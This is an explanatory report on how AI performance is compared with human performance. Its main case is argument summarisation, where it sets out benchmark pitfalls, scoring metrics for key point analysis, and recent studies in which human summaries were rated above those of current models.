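# Do AI systems now outperform humans at summarising arguments, mathematics and coding, and how broad are the gains?

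## What would show that a machine outperforms people at a task?

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code and mathematical proofs. Researchers and companies regularly compare these models with people, and claims that a model is "better than humans" at some task are now common. The evidence for these claims varies considerably by field. By late 2026, models had settled well-known open problems in mathematics. Models also do very well on many programming tests, though each test covers only a small part of an engineer's job. In argument summarisation, which condenses many arguments on a question into a short set of statements, human writers did better than models in the largest recent comparison.

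### Better than whom?

A claim to outperform people needs a particular set of people, and there are four usual candidates. One is the typical person. On ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, the best model gave the right time in 50.1% of cases and people in 90.1%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. Another is the trained professional. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, specialists average about 70%, while Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, put leading models at 85 to 88%. A machine can also beat the best individual, as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did in 1997 when it won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Or it can do what a whole profession has failed to do over time, for instance by proving a conjecture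 on which mathematicians have worked for decades. (Plenty of open problems have had only a handful of people's attention, so the weight of a solution depends on how hard anyone had tried.)

A machine can meet a harder one of these standards and still fail an easier one. Stanford HAI, for example, reports the clock result alongside an AI system's gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Research papers also often use "superhuman" in a modest sense. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses it for scores above average human accuracy on the same questions.

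Such a comparison uses a human baseline, which is the measured performance of specified people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Researchers obtain baselines in very different ways, but can label them all "human" in a chart. *VISTA* (2026), a study of AI systems in visual and interactive tasks, took its human figures from several existing benchmarks. The figures for GameWorld come from two computer science graduate students, and *VISTA* uses the novice of the two as its reference. For AI GameStore, researchers recruited 106 players through an online service, and the reference is their median score.

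Human baselines may also leave out failed attempts. *Think Fast* (2026) measured how long people recruited through professional networks took to solve various problems. They made 733 attempts and succeeded in 495, and only the successes were included in the timings. This is a sensible way to measure how long a solution takes, but readers who treat the timings as ordinary human performance will overrate the participants, who failed in about a third of their attempts.

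Benchmark papers often don't compare models with people. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 32.4% of the papers compared their results with a human baseline, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores. Practice may have improved since 2024, but Romero and colleagues (2026) still criticise studies for using small samples of whoever was easy to recruit and for testing people and models on different items.

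*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing the machine with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and work under the same instructions and with the same tools as the machine. The reported result would be the percentage of the sample that the machine outperforms. The paper recommends the 99th percentile as a demanding target, rather than the sample's best score, because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Such a sample suits comparisons with the typical person, but it would contain very few research mathematicians.

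Romero and colleagues would instead grade each question by the share p of the world's population that could answer it, with a difficulty level of −log(p). In base ten, a question that one person in ten can answer has level 1, and one that one person in a hundred can answer has level 2. The scale makes different tests comparable. Its weakness is that nobody has tested the world's population, so a language model estimates p by extrapolating from groups such as the pupils in international school surveys.

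### What each kind of evidence can show

Most claims rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is useful because anyone can rerun it on the next system, but it covers only tasks that fit its format. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Summary charts add another distortion. Stanford HAI plots each year's best model as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means 5% better than the baseline. This compares the best model with whichever group of people the benchmark's makers tested.

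Contests have new problems and skilled people who want to win. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours. Google had scored 28 the year before, enough for silver. These results are good evidence of ability on hard, short problems with known solutions. But an Olympiad has only six problems and its entrants are school pupils, so a medal is little evidence of ability to do research that takes a professional months.

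Where a task has no single right answer, as with summaries, researchers can run a blind preference study, in which readers compare two texts without knowing which came from a machine. The result measures what those readers liked, so a fluent text containing a false statement can win if nobody checks the statement. These studies are also weaker than their reputation suggests. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 recent papers in which people judged long machine-written texts, whether blind or not. Among the papers that gave a number, the median was three judges. Only 9% of the papers reported statistical metrics, and none used a power analysis, which calculates how many judgements a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Mei and colleagues counted what the papers reported, so some studies may have been more careful than their write-ups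 show.

In a field experiment, researchers give an AI tool to a random part of a workforce and compare output over weeks or months. This tests the tool under conditions that benchmarks leave out, such as unclear instructions, colleagues and old code. However, the experiment compares people who have the tool with people who don't, rather than a machine with a person, and the tool is usually out of date by the time the results appear.

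Solving an open problem is the most direct evidence that a machine has gone beyond what people had achieved. The model cannot have memorised the answer, unless the solution was already in some forgotten paper. But successes make the news while failed attempts on other problems mostly go unrecorded, so a solved problem shows that the machine can do such work and very little about how often it succeeds. Somebody must also check the solution, by hand or with a language such as Lean, in which a computer can verify a proof step by step.

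### Time, cost, tools and the number of attempts

Any of these results can change with the conditions. Burnell and colleagues point out that a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is worth much more than one that takes six hours, though both would get the same mark for correctness. *cua-speedrun* (2026) compared systems on OSWorld2, a benchmark of computer desktop tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest under any time limit, but when spending was limited, the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 were sometimes the better choice.

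The tools are part of what engineers call the harness, the software around a model during a test, which also sets its memory, time limits and number of attempts. The same model can score very differently in two harnesses. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model with that difference to concluding that a person has become more intelligent because someone handed them a calculator. They still recommend testing the model and harness together, since people will use them together. A comparison with humans should therefore give the humans their tools too, or the report should state that they did not have them.

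Allowing a model more attempts can raise its score even if the model has not improved. Suppose a model solves a given problem on 20% of single attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance of at least one correct answer in ten is about 89%. For a success rate p and k attempts, the formula is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

That gain is useful only if someone can pick out the correct answer. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, apply a version of this formula to several models at once and state that it assumes a judge who never errs and costs nothing. Under that assumption, they estimate that perfect selection among repeated answers from each of 21 models would remove 82% of the errors that the best single model makes on a benchmark, averaged over 16 benchmarks. This figure is an upper bound on what a real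 selection method could achieve. Most of the researchers work at a company, Martian.

Without a checker, extra attempts may not help. Someone who picks one of the ten answers at random will be right 20% of the time, the same as with a single attempt. Choosing the most common answer helps if the correct one turns up more often than any single wrong one, but if half of all attempts give the same wrong answer, that answer will usually be chosen. A fallible checker gives part of the benefit of a perfect one. If it accepts every correct answer and one in ten wrong answers, and the user takes the first answer it accepts, ten attempts give a correct result about 69% of the time.

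A reported 20% is often an average over a whole benchmark. If the model always solves one fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, its score after ten attempts is still 20%, however good the checker. Real benchmarks fall between this case and the 89% expected if the model had an independent 20% chance on every attempt at every problem, and finding out where requires running the repeated attempts. A person sitting an exam, by contrast, normally gets one attempt.

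### Faults in the test itself

A model's training text may have included the test items or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) raises this problem with headline claims that a model outperforms most people on the bar exam, or experts on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Such claims typically rest on tests whose questions and answers have been online for years, whereas the people in the comparison saw the questions for the first time. The usual remedy, which Burnell and colleagues ask for, is to keep a test private, but 38.2% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

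Some test items are wrong. If 5% of the official answers are mistaken, a perfect solver should score about 95%, and a model that scores 99% has probably learned the mistakes. The share of faulty items is less certain than the published figures suggest. Stanford HAI reports rates of invalid questions from 2% on the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. But its chart labels these figures "Precision@50", which normally means the share of truly faulty items among the 50 that a detection method ranks as most suspect. If the label has that meaning here, the rate for the whole of GSM8K would be far lower than 42%. In programming, the automatic tests can be faulty, and some in the benchmark SWE-bench reject correct solutions.

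Even a sound, private test becomes saturated when top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. A saturated test also can't show how far a machine has surpassed people. If experts score 95%, the largest lead it can measure is five percentage points.

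The same paper shows that models with equal top scores can still differ in ability. The researchers took only problems that models had solved correctly and had another language model compare the written solutions in pairs. These comparisons predicted the models' performance on harder problems with about one-fifth the error of predictions based on scores alone. The method was less reliable when the technology changed. Judge models from late 2024 underrated the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

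### The ceiling set by human answers

Many benchmarks score a model by its agreement with answers that people wrote. For example, a benchmark may score a summary by its overlap with a human writer's reference summary, giving full marks to a copy of the reference. A model that includes an important argument the writer overlooked gains no marks for it and may lose some for the extra words. The model can still outscore a second human writer, but this shows only that its summary was closer to the reference. Such a score cannot by itself show performance above the human level. This problem affects key point analysis, a form of argument summarisation in which one sentence stands for a group of similar arguments.

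Agreement is an especially poor guide when people disagree with each other. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people a sample of questions from nine benchmarks of social, moral and common-sense judgement. On average, participants chose the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a task that asks whether a remark is supportive, they chose it 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. A model that reproduced every official answer would appear to beat people by thirty percentage points, most likely because it had learned the habits of whoever wrote the answers. Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective tasks, so their figure does not apply to algebra. *HUME* (2025), which measured human performance on 16 datasets for sorting and comparing texts, also found that low agreement often pointed to a badly designed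 task.

In mathematics, an official answer can be correct regardless of who wrote it, so a model that gets more of these answers right than the experts has outperformed them on those questions. Somebody has already answered every question that has an answer key, so such a test can show that a machine beats most people, or even each person who took it, but not that it has surpassed the whole profession. Showing that requires a score that doesn't depend on a stored human answer. A proof checker can accept a proof that nobody has written before, and a test suite can pass a program that no engineer would have thought of. There is no equivalent for a summary of a debate, so readers still have to judge its quality.

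## Do language models summarise arguments better than people?

Language models summarise arguments better than the software that preceded them. It is much less clear whether they do it better than people, because most studies of argument summaries compare machines only with other machines. The strongest comparisons with human writers use other material, such as news, novels, laws and medical research. In two such comparisons from 2026, readers rated the human summaries higher overall, though in one the lead over the best model was small enough to be due to chance.

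### How the task works

Key point analysis, which Bar-Haim and colleagues introduced in 2020, takes a set of arguments on the same side of one topic and produces a short list of key points, each with a count of the arguments that match it. Suppose a school asks parents whether it should abandon uniforms, and 200 argue for keeping them. Many will make the same few points in different words. The list might include "uniforms reduce bullying" (70 arguments) and "uniforms save money" (55). The counts show how common each point was, which an ordinary summary rarely does.

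In *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues describe two ways to build a system that summarises arguments. One is to find candidate key points and then match the arguments to them. BarH, by Bar-Haim and colleagues, uses a small language model to score each argument for quality and keeps the best as candidates, excluding any that run to several sentences, exceed 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) or begin with a pronoun. A second model scores how well each remaining argument matches each candidate and assigns it to the best one. BarH then ranks the candidates by number of matches and deletes any that closely match a higher-ranked one. Its key points are therefore sentences that participants wrote, so it may miss a point that nobody made briefly. A large language model can do the first step instead, by reading all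 the arguments and writing either 12 to 20 candidates for the later steps to filter, or 4 to 8 key points that need little filtering.

The alternative is to group similar arguments first and then write one key point for each group. Altemeyer and colleagues built a system, MCArgSum, that does this by merging the most similar groups of arguments until no two are similar enough to merge. A language model then receives all the groups at once, so it can avoid repeating a key point. Because an argument in the wrong group can distort the result, the researchers tell the model that the groups are imperfect and ask for a key point that fits most of the arguments in each.

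### Scoring a list of key points

Most research on the task has used ArgKP21, a collection of short arguments on 31 controversial topics. According to Gurjar, Goyal and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *ARGCMV*, expert debaters wrote the key points for each topic and crowd workers matched the arguments to them. A system's score depends on how well its output agrees with the experts' list. Take n output sentences a and m reference key points r, and let f(a, r) measure how similar two sentences are in meaning. The main scores are then:

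- Soft precision = (1/n) Σₐ maxᵣ f(a, r), the average similarity between each output and its closest reference.
- Soft recall = (1/m) Σᵣ maxₐ f(a, r), the average similarity between each reference and its closest output.
- Coverage = the number of references that at least one output covers, divided by m.
- Redundancy = 1 − (the number of distinct points among the outputs, divided by n).

In the school example, suppose the experts listed five reasons for keeping uniforms: less bullying, lower cost, better concentration, a sense of belonging and easier mornings. A system returns six sentences, saying that uniforms reduce bullying, cost parents less, save families money, help pupils concentrate, create school spirit and help staff spot intruders. These cover four of the five references, all but easier mornings, so coverage is 4/5 = 0.80. The two sentences about money make the same point, so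 the six sentences contain five distinct points and redundancy is 1 − 5/6, or about 0.17.

Coverage should be measured alongside redundancy because a system could cover almost anything with a long enough list. Soft precision doesn't penalise repetition. If the closest-match similarities are 0.9 for bullying, 0.8 for each of the two sentences about money, 0.8 for concentration, 0.7 for school spirit and 0.2 for intruders, soft precision is 4.2/6 = 0.70. Deleting one of the duplicate sentences about money improves the list but lowers the score to 3.4/5 = 0.68.

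Coverage has weaknesses too. Like any measure based on a human answer key, it gives no credit for points the key leaves out, so the sentence about intruders earns nothing even if 20 parents made that argument. A missing point also lowers the score by the same amount whether two parents raised it or 70 did (whether summaries of public opinion keep the views of minorities is a separate problem).

### Progress over older systems

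Altemeyer and colleagues first tested which automatic scores agree with human judgement. Four annotators with experience in the field compared 126 machine-written summaries of ArgKP21 debates with the experts' lists. They counted how many of the experts' points each summary covered and how many distinct points it made. The annotators agreed fairly well, with an average correlation between pairs of 0.70 for coverage and 0.72 for redundancy, where 1 is perfect agreement.

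Across all topics, soft recall's correlation with the annotators' average coverage never exceeded 0.27, and with BLEURT, a similarity measure that earlier work had recommended, it was only 0.03. The researchers also tested a model judge, which is a language model that scores the output of other models. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini make the same counts as the annotators, and at its best setting it reached correlations of 0.77 for coverage and 0.85 for redundancy. These are higher than the correlations between individual annotators, but the average of four people's scores is easier to match than one person's, because individual quirks partly cancel out.

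The researchers then used this judge to compare systems, with a score that gives two-thirds of the weight to coverage and one-third to (1 − redundancy). The uniform example would score 0.81. On the three test topics of ArgKP21, the original BarH scored 0.848, and a version in which the language model Qwen3-32B wrote the key points scored 0.925. All of the improvement came from coverage, which rose from 0.82 to 0.94, while redundancy got slightly worse, rising from 0.09 to 0.11. On a second collection, from an online debate forum, the score rose from 0.770 to 0.900. But Llama 3.3 lowered BarH's score on ArgKP21, apparently because it wrote clipped phrases such as "Offers freedom" where other models wrote full sentences. Of 16 ways to add a language model to the two older candidate-first systems, nine beat the original system on ArgKP21.

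These gains are probably real, though their size is uncertain. The researchers tried several settings for each system and reported only the best score, which inflates the results of systems with many settings to try. The annotators did not see any output from the Qwen models, so only the model judge's scores support Qwen3-32B's lead. All the models are newer than the test data and may have been trained on it. It is less likely that the judge produced the gains by favouring models from its own maker, OpenAI, since OpenAI's GPT-4o finished behind Qwen3-32B.

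These results don't compare the system with a person, because the only human summary in the study was the answer key. A score of 0.925 means the system recovered most of what the experts had written, with little repetition. A fair test would blindly compare the system's summaries with other people's summaries of the same arguments.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Arg-LLaDA*, asked trained annotators to rate anonymous summaries of claims and evidence on a five-point scale. Their own system, which fills in a blank summary and revises it over several passes, averaged 4.7 for coverage, and Google's Gemini 2.5 averaged 4.5. However, all the summaries came from machines, so the ratings don't show how a careful human writer would have scored. Li and colleagues also report that soft scores rose and fell with their annotators' ratings, which conflicts with Altemeyer and colleagues' findings. Until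 someone resolves the disagreement, a high soft score on its own is weak evidence of a good summary.

### Longer arguments

ArgKP21 is also an easy version of the task. Its arguments average about 20 tokens and stand alone, and over 95% match at most one key point. Gurjar and colleagues built ArgCMV to be closer to real debate. It contains 12,262 arguments on 3,131 topics from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. These arguments average 197 tokens, often refer to what the other person said earlier, and mix facts with anecdotes and rhetorical questions. About three-quarters match more than one key point. Gurjar and colleagues report that existing systems adapt poorly to this material, as do smaller open models.

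ArgCMV can't show how models compare with people either, because GPT-4o-mini wrote its reference key points. A person who wrote better ones could lose marks for departing from the model's list. Two of the researchers checked about 130 arguments by hand. One found that the model had missed at least one key point in 16% of them, and the other found 17%. But they often disagreed about which arguments these were, with a kappa of 0.33 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means full agreement). People evidently find it hard to identify the key points of a long argument, which limits how precise any human baseline for this task could be.

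Omissions are also the main fault in machine summaries of long legal documents. Elaraby and Litman (2026), in *ARC*, split each important argument in a document into single facts and measured the share of those facts that a summary included. The summary's score is the average of these shares. In one case about a search warrant, a model's summary included one of three facts about the legal issue, one of three about the judge's reasoning and all of those about the conclusion, so it scored the average of 1/3, 1/3 and 1, or about 0.56.

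Elaraby and Litman tested eight small open models, each with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On 100 legal opinions, the best model scored 0.68 and the human summaries 0.99. The study treats the human summary as the upper limit, so the human score is mainly a check that the metric works. The other test set, 40 articles on computer graphics, allows a fairer comparison because annotators had separately rated how relevant each sentence was to a summary. On these articles, the human summaries scored 0.84 and the best model 0.80. With a different model as judge, the gap was under 0.01. The models had some help, because their instructions set a length equal to that of the longest human summary.

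The difference between the two collections probably comes from where the arguments appear in the text. Only about 8% of the text in the legal opinions contains the argument, and it can be anywhere in the opinion, but the models drew mostly on the beginning and the end. Among the larger models, Qwen-2.5-14B summarised the legal opinions best. It left out 36% of the important facts but misstated only 2%. A reader can check a doubtful statement against the source, but can only notice an omission by reading the whole source. Much larger models may omit less, but we can't tell from this study.

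### Human writers against five current models

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison with people. It compares human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The texts were Chinese web novels, scientific papers rewritten for the public, groups of news articles about one event, recorded scientific talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages. None of these is a collection of arguments. The researchers used the models between March and May 2026, so the results don't cover later models.

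For each of 1,820 texts, three crowd workers saw the source and six unlabelled summaries in random order, and did not know that a person had written one of the summaries. They marked each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness (whether the source supports the summary's claims), coherence and conciseness, and then ranked all six. To qualify, workers had to take a test and give marks that agreed with a subject expert's, and 167 of 787 candidates passed.

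The human summary ranked above the model's in 66 to 90% of pairings, depending on the model and the type of text. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than every model's on informativeness and faithfulness, but the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than people's on coherence.

Many of the human summaries had been public for years, so the models might have been trained on them. Liu and colleagues therefore had 81 screened crowd workers write 120 new summaries, 24 for each type of text. The writers could consult reference works but not AI tools, and had up to two hours for each summary. The table shows how much higher the new summaries scored on the five-point scale than the five models' summaries, on average. A minus sign means the models scored higher.

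| Source text | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese web novels | +0.45 | +0.38 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Science for the public | +0.43 | +0.45 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| News | +0.44 | +0.38 | −0.08 | +0.08 |
| Scientific talks | +0.39 | +0.32 | −0.09 | −0.03 |
| EU laws | +0.51 | +0.44 | −0.05 | −0.07 |

The new summaries had a larger lead than the old ones in informativeness and faithfulness for every type of text. This makes it hard to attribute the human advantage to a few gifted professional writers, though two hours per summary is more than most people would spend.

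The models worked under tighter conditions, each writing one summary in a single pass with a limit of 1,024 tokens. When the researchers told the models to list the main claims and evidence before writing, people's win rate on informativeness fell from 71% to 66%. A more elaborate harness might narrow the gap further. Models are also far quicker. MCArgSum with GPT-4o took about four seconds to summarise one side of an ArgKP21 debate.

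How far these results apply to arguments is a matter of judgement. Completeness matters in key point analysis, and people did best on it. Each key point is also only one sentence, so a model can gain little from smooth prose. But a person sorting thousands of short, repetitive comments will tire and lose count, and none of the five text types tests for that.

### Why earlier studies preferred the models

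In 2023 Pu and colleagues ran a similar comparison and found that people preferred the models' summaries. They concluded that conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary. Liu and colleagues think that such results depend heavily on what readers are asked. A reader who only has to pick the better summary can be swayed by fluent writing and overlook what is missing. Suppose a human summary is 0.4 points more informative than a model's and 0.2 points less coherent. A reader who weights the two qualities equally will prefer the human summary, but one who gives coherence three times as much weight will prefer the model's.

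This can't be the whole explanation, because the win rates of 66 to 90% also come from an overall ranking. Liu and colleagues' annotators had to mark informativeness and faithfulness as well as rank the summaries, which may have made them look harder for missing content. The quality of the human summaries matters too. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study of news by Zhang and colleagues, in which the models' summaries were judged roughly equal to new ones written by professional freelancers. Separating these causes would require showing the same summaries to similar readers and changing only the question they are asked.

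Liu and colleagues tested the claim that people make more factual errors than models, using four automatic methods that split each summary into single claims and look for evidence. When both the source text and the web counted as evidence, human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average than the models' summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. When only the source counted, the human summaries of scientific papers fell to 0.69, below all five models, which scored between 0.72 and 0.75. This is probably because science writers add true background that isn't in the paper, which a source-only check counts as made up. On the other four types of text, people scored higher whether or not the web counted. GPT-5.4 did all the checking, including of its own summaries, so any bias towards its own writing would have raised at least one model's scores.

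### Can models judge summaries?

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models as judges. These models have known biases. Their verdicts can depend on the order of the texts, and they tend to favour fluent, generic writing and overrate text that resembles their own.

Liu and colleagues also used their five models as judges, shuffling the summaries, hiding their origins and discarding each model's judgments of its own work. The judges preferred the human summary in 70 to 95% of pairings, a slightly wider margin than the crowd workers gave. They agreed with the human majority on 72 to 84% of pairs, depending on the judge and the quality being judged. Models with similar training may still share biases that this procedure can't remove. But a shared bias towards machine prose can't explain the result, because it would have favoured the models' summaries.

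The discarded verdicts indicate how strong self-preference can be. People led Claude on faithfulness by 0.49 points without Claude's marks for its own work, but by only 0.26 with them. For one judge in five to move the average that far, its marks must differ from the others' average by more than a point, on a scale that spans four points. GPT-5.4's marks for its own work turned a small human lead on coherence into a deficit. Liu and colleagues suggest that the bias is most visible on qualities of form, such as coherence, because it changed who was ahead only on those. Their own figures show larger shifts on faithfulness for Claude and Qwen, but the human lead there was too big to overturn.

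In the judges' ratings, people's lead on informativeness also grew with the length of the scientific papers, from 0.18 points on the shortest third to 0.54 on the longest third. The models' small advantage in coherence disappeared as the papers got longer. This fits the omissions that Elaraby and Litman found in summaries of long legal opinions, although they tested much weaker models.

### Specialists in one field

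Crowd workers may miss errors that an expert would spot. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten headache specialists each wrote 200 to 300 words on a different clinical question. Three models (Anthropic's Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) answered the same ten questions using abstracts of relevant articles that software found in the medical database PubMed. Each specialist then assessed all four answers to five of the other questions, without knowing who had written each answer.

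The specialists' summaries did best overall. They were the first choice in 26 of 50 assessments and scored higher than GPT-4o's on all four scales by statistically significant margins, but none of their differences from Sonnet's was significant. On ten-point scales, the specialists scored 9.14 for correctness to Sonnet's 9.12, 8.86 for completeness to Sonnet's 8.40, and 8.14 for usefulness to Sonnet's 7.34, and both scored 9.52 for conciseness. If the two were equally useful, a usefulness gap at least that large would turn up in about 6% of such studies (p = 0.057).

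With only ten questions, the study could easily miss a real difference, so the result doesn't show that Sonnet matched the specialists. The blinding was also imperfect, as the assessors picked out the human summary 64% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and some named typing errors as a clue. A specialist who recognises a colleague's work may think better of it. But the assessors also gave reasons unrelated to recognition, such as well-chosen references, drug doses and judgement from clinical experience. The software gave the models only abstracts, which often lack such detail, and this may explain part of their disadvantage.

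## Do AI summaries of public debate represent everyone's views?

AI summaries of public debate tend to represent common opinions somewhat better than unusual ones. Human summaries may have the same weakness, but the study that measured the gap did not include any. Governments already use language models to sort responses to public consultations and to summarise asylum interviews. The time savings are large and fairly certain, but there is much less evidence that the work has improved. Omissions are more serious here than in a news summary, because the decision may affect the person whose argument was left out.

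### Scoring a summary from each person's point of view

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measures how well a summary reflects each contributor, whereas coverage depends on a reference list. The researchers asked ten questions on subjects such as tariffs, tipping and health insurance, and collected written opinions from 300 Americans on each question, for a total of 3,000.

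Five language models then wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions. A further 4,500 people each wrote their own view on one of the questions and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected that view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. The researchers trained a small model to predict these ratings. Finally, 18 models summarised the original opinions, and the small model scored each summary against every opinion in its sample.

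The judge's scores run from 0 to 1, and a difference of 0.125 equals one point on the five-point scale. The models' overall averages ranged from 0.550 to 0.622, a spread of about 0.6 of a point on that scale. Scores rose as the sample grew from 10 opinions to about 100 and then levelled off.

The researchers first looked for minority opinions using software that picks out texts whose meaning is unlike that of their neighbours. Across the ten questions, these opinions scored 0.036 lower for representation than the rest, or about 0.3 points on the five-point scale. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the difference was only 0.001. The gap for minority opinions ranged from 0.031 to 0.040 across the models.

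For each of two questions, the researchers also asked 1,000 new participants whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. Those who said yes scored up to 0.08 lower (about 0.6 points) on the question about tariffs, and about 0.02 lower on the question about how AI had changed their lives.

The two methods picked out largely different people. One participant made the unusual argument that tariffs help restart conversations about race, but did not feel part of a minority. Another did feel part of one, but had only expressed the common view that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and more data was needed. Neither method identifies the smaller side in a vote. On tariffs, the software looked for unusual opinions separately among supporters, opponents and the undecided. The study is therefore better evidence that models neglect unusual reasons and people who feel outnumbered than that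 they neglect the smaller side.

Some of this gap is probably unavoidable, since a short summary has to give more room to a reason 80 people gave than to one a single person gave. Comparing the summaries with human-written ones would show how much of the gap a careful writer could avoid. The judge may also have created part of the gap. Its predictions had a correlation of only about 0.5 with individual ratings, and if it is worse at detecting unusual opinions in a summary, it will underrate how well the summary represents them. The random groups don't rule this out, because they contain mostly ordinary opinions.

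General-purpose models were even worse judges, and the correlation between their ratings and people's never exceeded 0.4. Altemeyer and colleagues' model judge did much better, but it only had to count points against a list, which is easier than predicting whether a person feels represented.

### Does a summary keep the balance of a debate?

A summary can mention both sides and still give a false impression of how much opposition there was. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, propose a way to measure this and try it on debates from the European Parliament. Their method has four steps:

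1. List the numbered provisions of the proposal under debate and the arguments in the speeches.
2. Have a language model label pairs of sentences as "support", "attack" or "no relation". The labels form a graph in which arguments point to provisions or to other arguments.
3. Calculate the strength of each provision, from 0 to 1.
4. Do the same for the summary, and compare the strengths.

Each provision starts with a strength of 0.5 and each argument with 0.2. An argument then gains or loses strength according to the arguments for and against it. If the arguments supporting a provision end up with strengths s₁ to sₙ, their combined support is S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ). The same formula gives the combined strength A of the arguments against the provision, and the provision's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5(S − A). A result above 0.5 means that support outweighs opposition.

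Provision 15 of a resolution on globalisation calls on the European Commission and member states to continue the Better Regulation programme. Its strength in the debate was 0.47, or slight opposition. A summary by Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, contained three arguments for it and one against. If all four had kept their starting strength, S would be 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, A would be 0.2 and the provision would score 0.64. It scored 0.89, presumably because other sentences in the summary strengthened the supporting arguments. Someone who read only this summary would think that almost everyone agreed with the provision. The larger Claude Sonnet kept five supporting arguments and six opposing ones, and the provision scored 0.54.

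In the two debates for which Cunningham and colleagues give full results, 52% and 40% of the provisions in Sonnet's summaries had a strength within 0.1 of their strength in the debate. The figures for Haiku's summaries were 30% and 0%. All four summaries scored between 0.82 and 0.84 on BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity in meaning, so it could not detect the difference.

These results probably exaggerate the distortion, because the formula pulls a provision's score towards 0.5 when there are many arguments on both sides. Suppose 40 arguments support a provision and 20 attack it, each with a strength of 0.2. S and A are then both close to 1, and the provision scores 0.51. A summary with four arguments for and two against has the same ratio, but the provision scores 0.62 and fails the test.

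The same study also measured the share of relevant arguments that favour a provision, which is simpler and avoids this problem. In the first debate the average share was 0.53, compared with 0.52 in Sonnet's summary and 0.58 in Haiku's. In the second it was 0.50, compared with 0.52 in Sonnet's summary and 0.65 in Haiku's. By this measure, Sonnet's summaries stayed close to the overall balance of the debates, while Haiku's leaned towards support.

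The labels are also unreliable. Haiku, which built the graphs, matched the experts' labels on 68% of test pairs, though the experts agreed with each other on only 77%. One of the "attacks" on provision 15, which concerns Better Regulation, is a complaint that the resolution favours large companies, and that doesn't seem to be an objection to the provision. Cunningham and colleagues didn't test any human summaries, so although their method can compare two models, it can't yet show whether either summarises better than a parliamentary clerk.

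### Drafting common ground

A well-known 2024 study in *Science* by Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared a system called the Habermas Machine with human mediators. Participants in small groups wrote their opinions on a political question, and the system drafted a statement that the group might endorse. Participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a person acting as mediator 56% of the time. This is a modest lead, and the mediators were not professionals.

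Finding common ground is also a different task from summarising a dispute. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* describes an earlier system by Bakker and colleagues (2022), who trained one model to predict whether each person would approve of a statement and used its predictions to steer another towards statements with wide approval. In a debate about school uniforms, everyone might endorse "pupils should feel comfortable at school". But a summary containing only that statement would be useless to a head teacher, who needs to know that half the parents want to abolish uniforms and why. The 56% figure is evidence that a model can write acceptable compromises, but not much evidence that it would report the disagreement fairly.

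### Sorting responses to consultations

Government consultation tools mostly use a version of key point analysis, with themes in place of key points. Officials can edit the list of themes and then write the report.

The British government's tool, Consult, sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. These are the government's own figures, reported in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), and they include no trial of people sorting the same responses by hand. A large saving is still easy to believe. In another consultation, reviewers took a median of 19 seconds per response to check Consult's labels, and even at that speed one person would need about 260 hours to sort 50,000 responses.

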